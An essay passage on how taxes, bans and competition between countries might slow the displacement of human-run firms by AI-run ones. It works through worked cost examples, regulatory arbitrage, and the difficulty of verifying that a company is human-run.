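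Slow tasks also limit what AI-run firms can gain. If a building takes 20 months to finish, and permits and construction account for 18 of them, a firm that does everything else instantly saves only 10% of the time. The advantage would grow if robots sped up construction or officials automated permits. Until then, AI-run competitors threaten builders much less than they threaten firms that sell software or translations.

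### Taxes, bans and competition between states

Governments could slow displacement by taxing AI-run firms, keeping them out of some industries or requiring human managers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal form that would let AI-run corporations hold assets. It argues that governments could tax and redistribute those assets, and that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that the vote would protect people. A government that lives on taxes from AI firms depends less on its citizens' work, as an oil state does, and may have less reason to listen to them.

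Individual companies may want a government to restrain them. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces its workers keeps all of the savings, but its rivals bear most of the loss when those workers spend less. Suppose each of ten firms can save $10 million a year by automating, and each firm that automates costs the group $15 million in sales, spread equally. A firm that automates alone gains $8.5 million, but if all ten automate, each ends up $5 million worse off. A law or tax could prevent this, but a promise among competitors would not. The result depends on the lost spending not returning in other ways, such as purchases by the firms' owners or government payments to former workers.

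A country that protects human-run organizations may lose business to one that does not. In one of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or "fall behind in significance". Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with its cost. Mowshowitz thinks limiting the use of AI would require even more coordination than preventing its development.

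How easily companies can escape these rules depends on the industry. A foreign railway cannot take over freight between Chicago and Denver, so the American crew rule raises costs without sending the work abroad. A rule that software companies must have human managers would be much easier to escape. So far, jurisdictions have moved in different directions. Utah has waived some of its medical licensing laws for AI companies, while several other American states have tightened their laws on AI therapy. But the savings at stake are still small, so this is only weak evidence of how jurisdictions would respond to larger ones.

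It also matters whether protection lowers a country's income once or slows its growth. If rules cover a fifth of the economy and raise costs there by 10%, the country gives up about 2% of its income. China's industrial policy already costs it about twice that. If the rules instead reduce annual growth by two percentage points, a rival that started at the same size will be twice as large after about 35 years.

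Even then, the slower country might survive. States seldom disappear because they are poor, and selection among them may well be weaker than selection among firms. War is the obvious exception, and Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to be one of the strongest reasons for governments to rely on AI. A country could try to automate its army while keeping people in charge of its hospitals and shops, but it would still need an economy large enough to pay for the army.

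Coordination between governments would remove much of this pressure if they could check that others were keeping to the agreement. An inspector can easily count the people in a train cab, but checking whether a company is human-run would mean finding out who actually makes its decisions. The company and its government might both prefer to avoid a close inspection.
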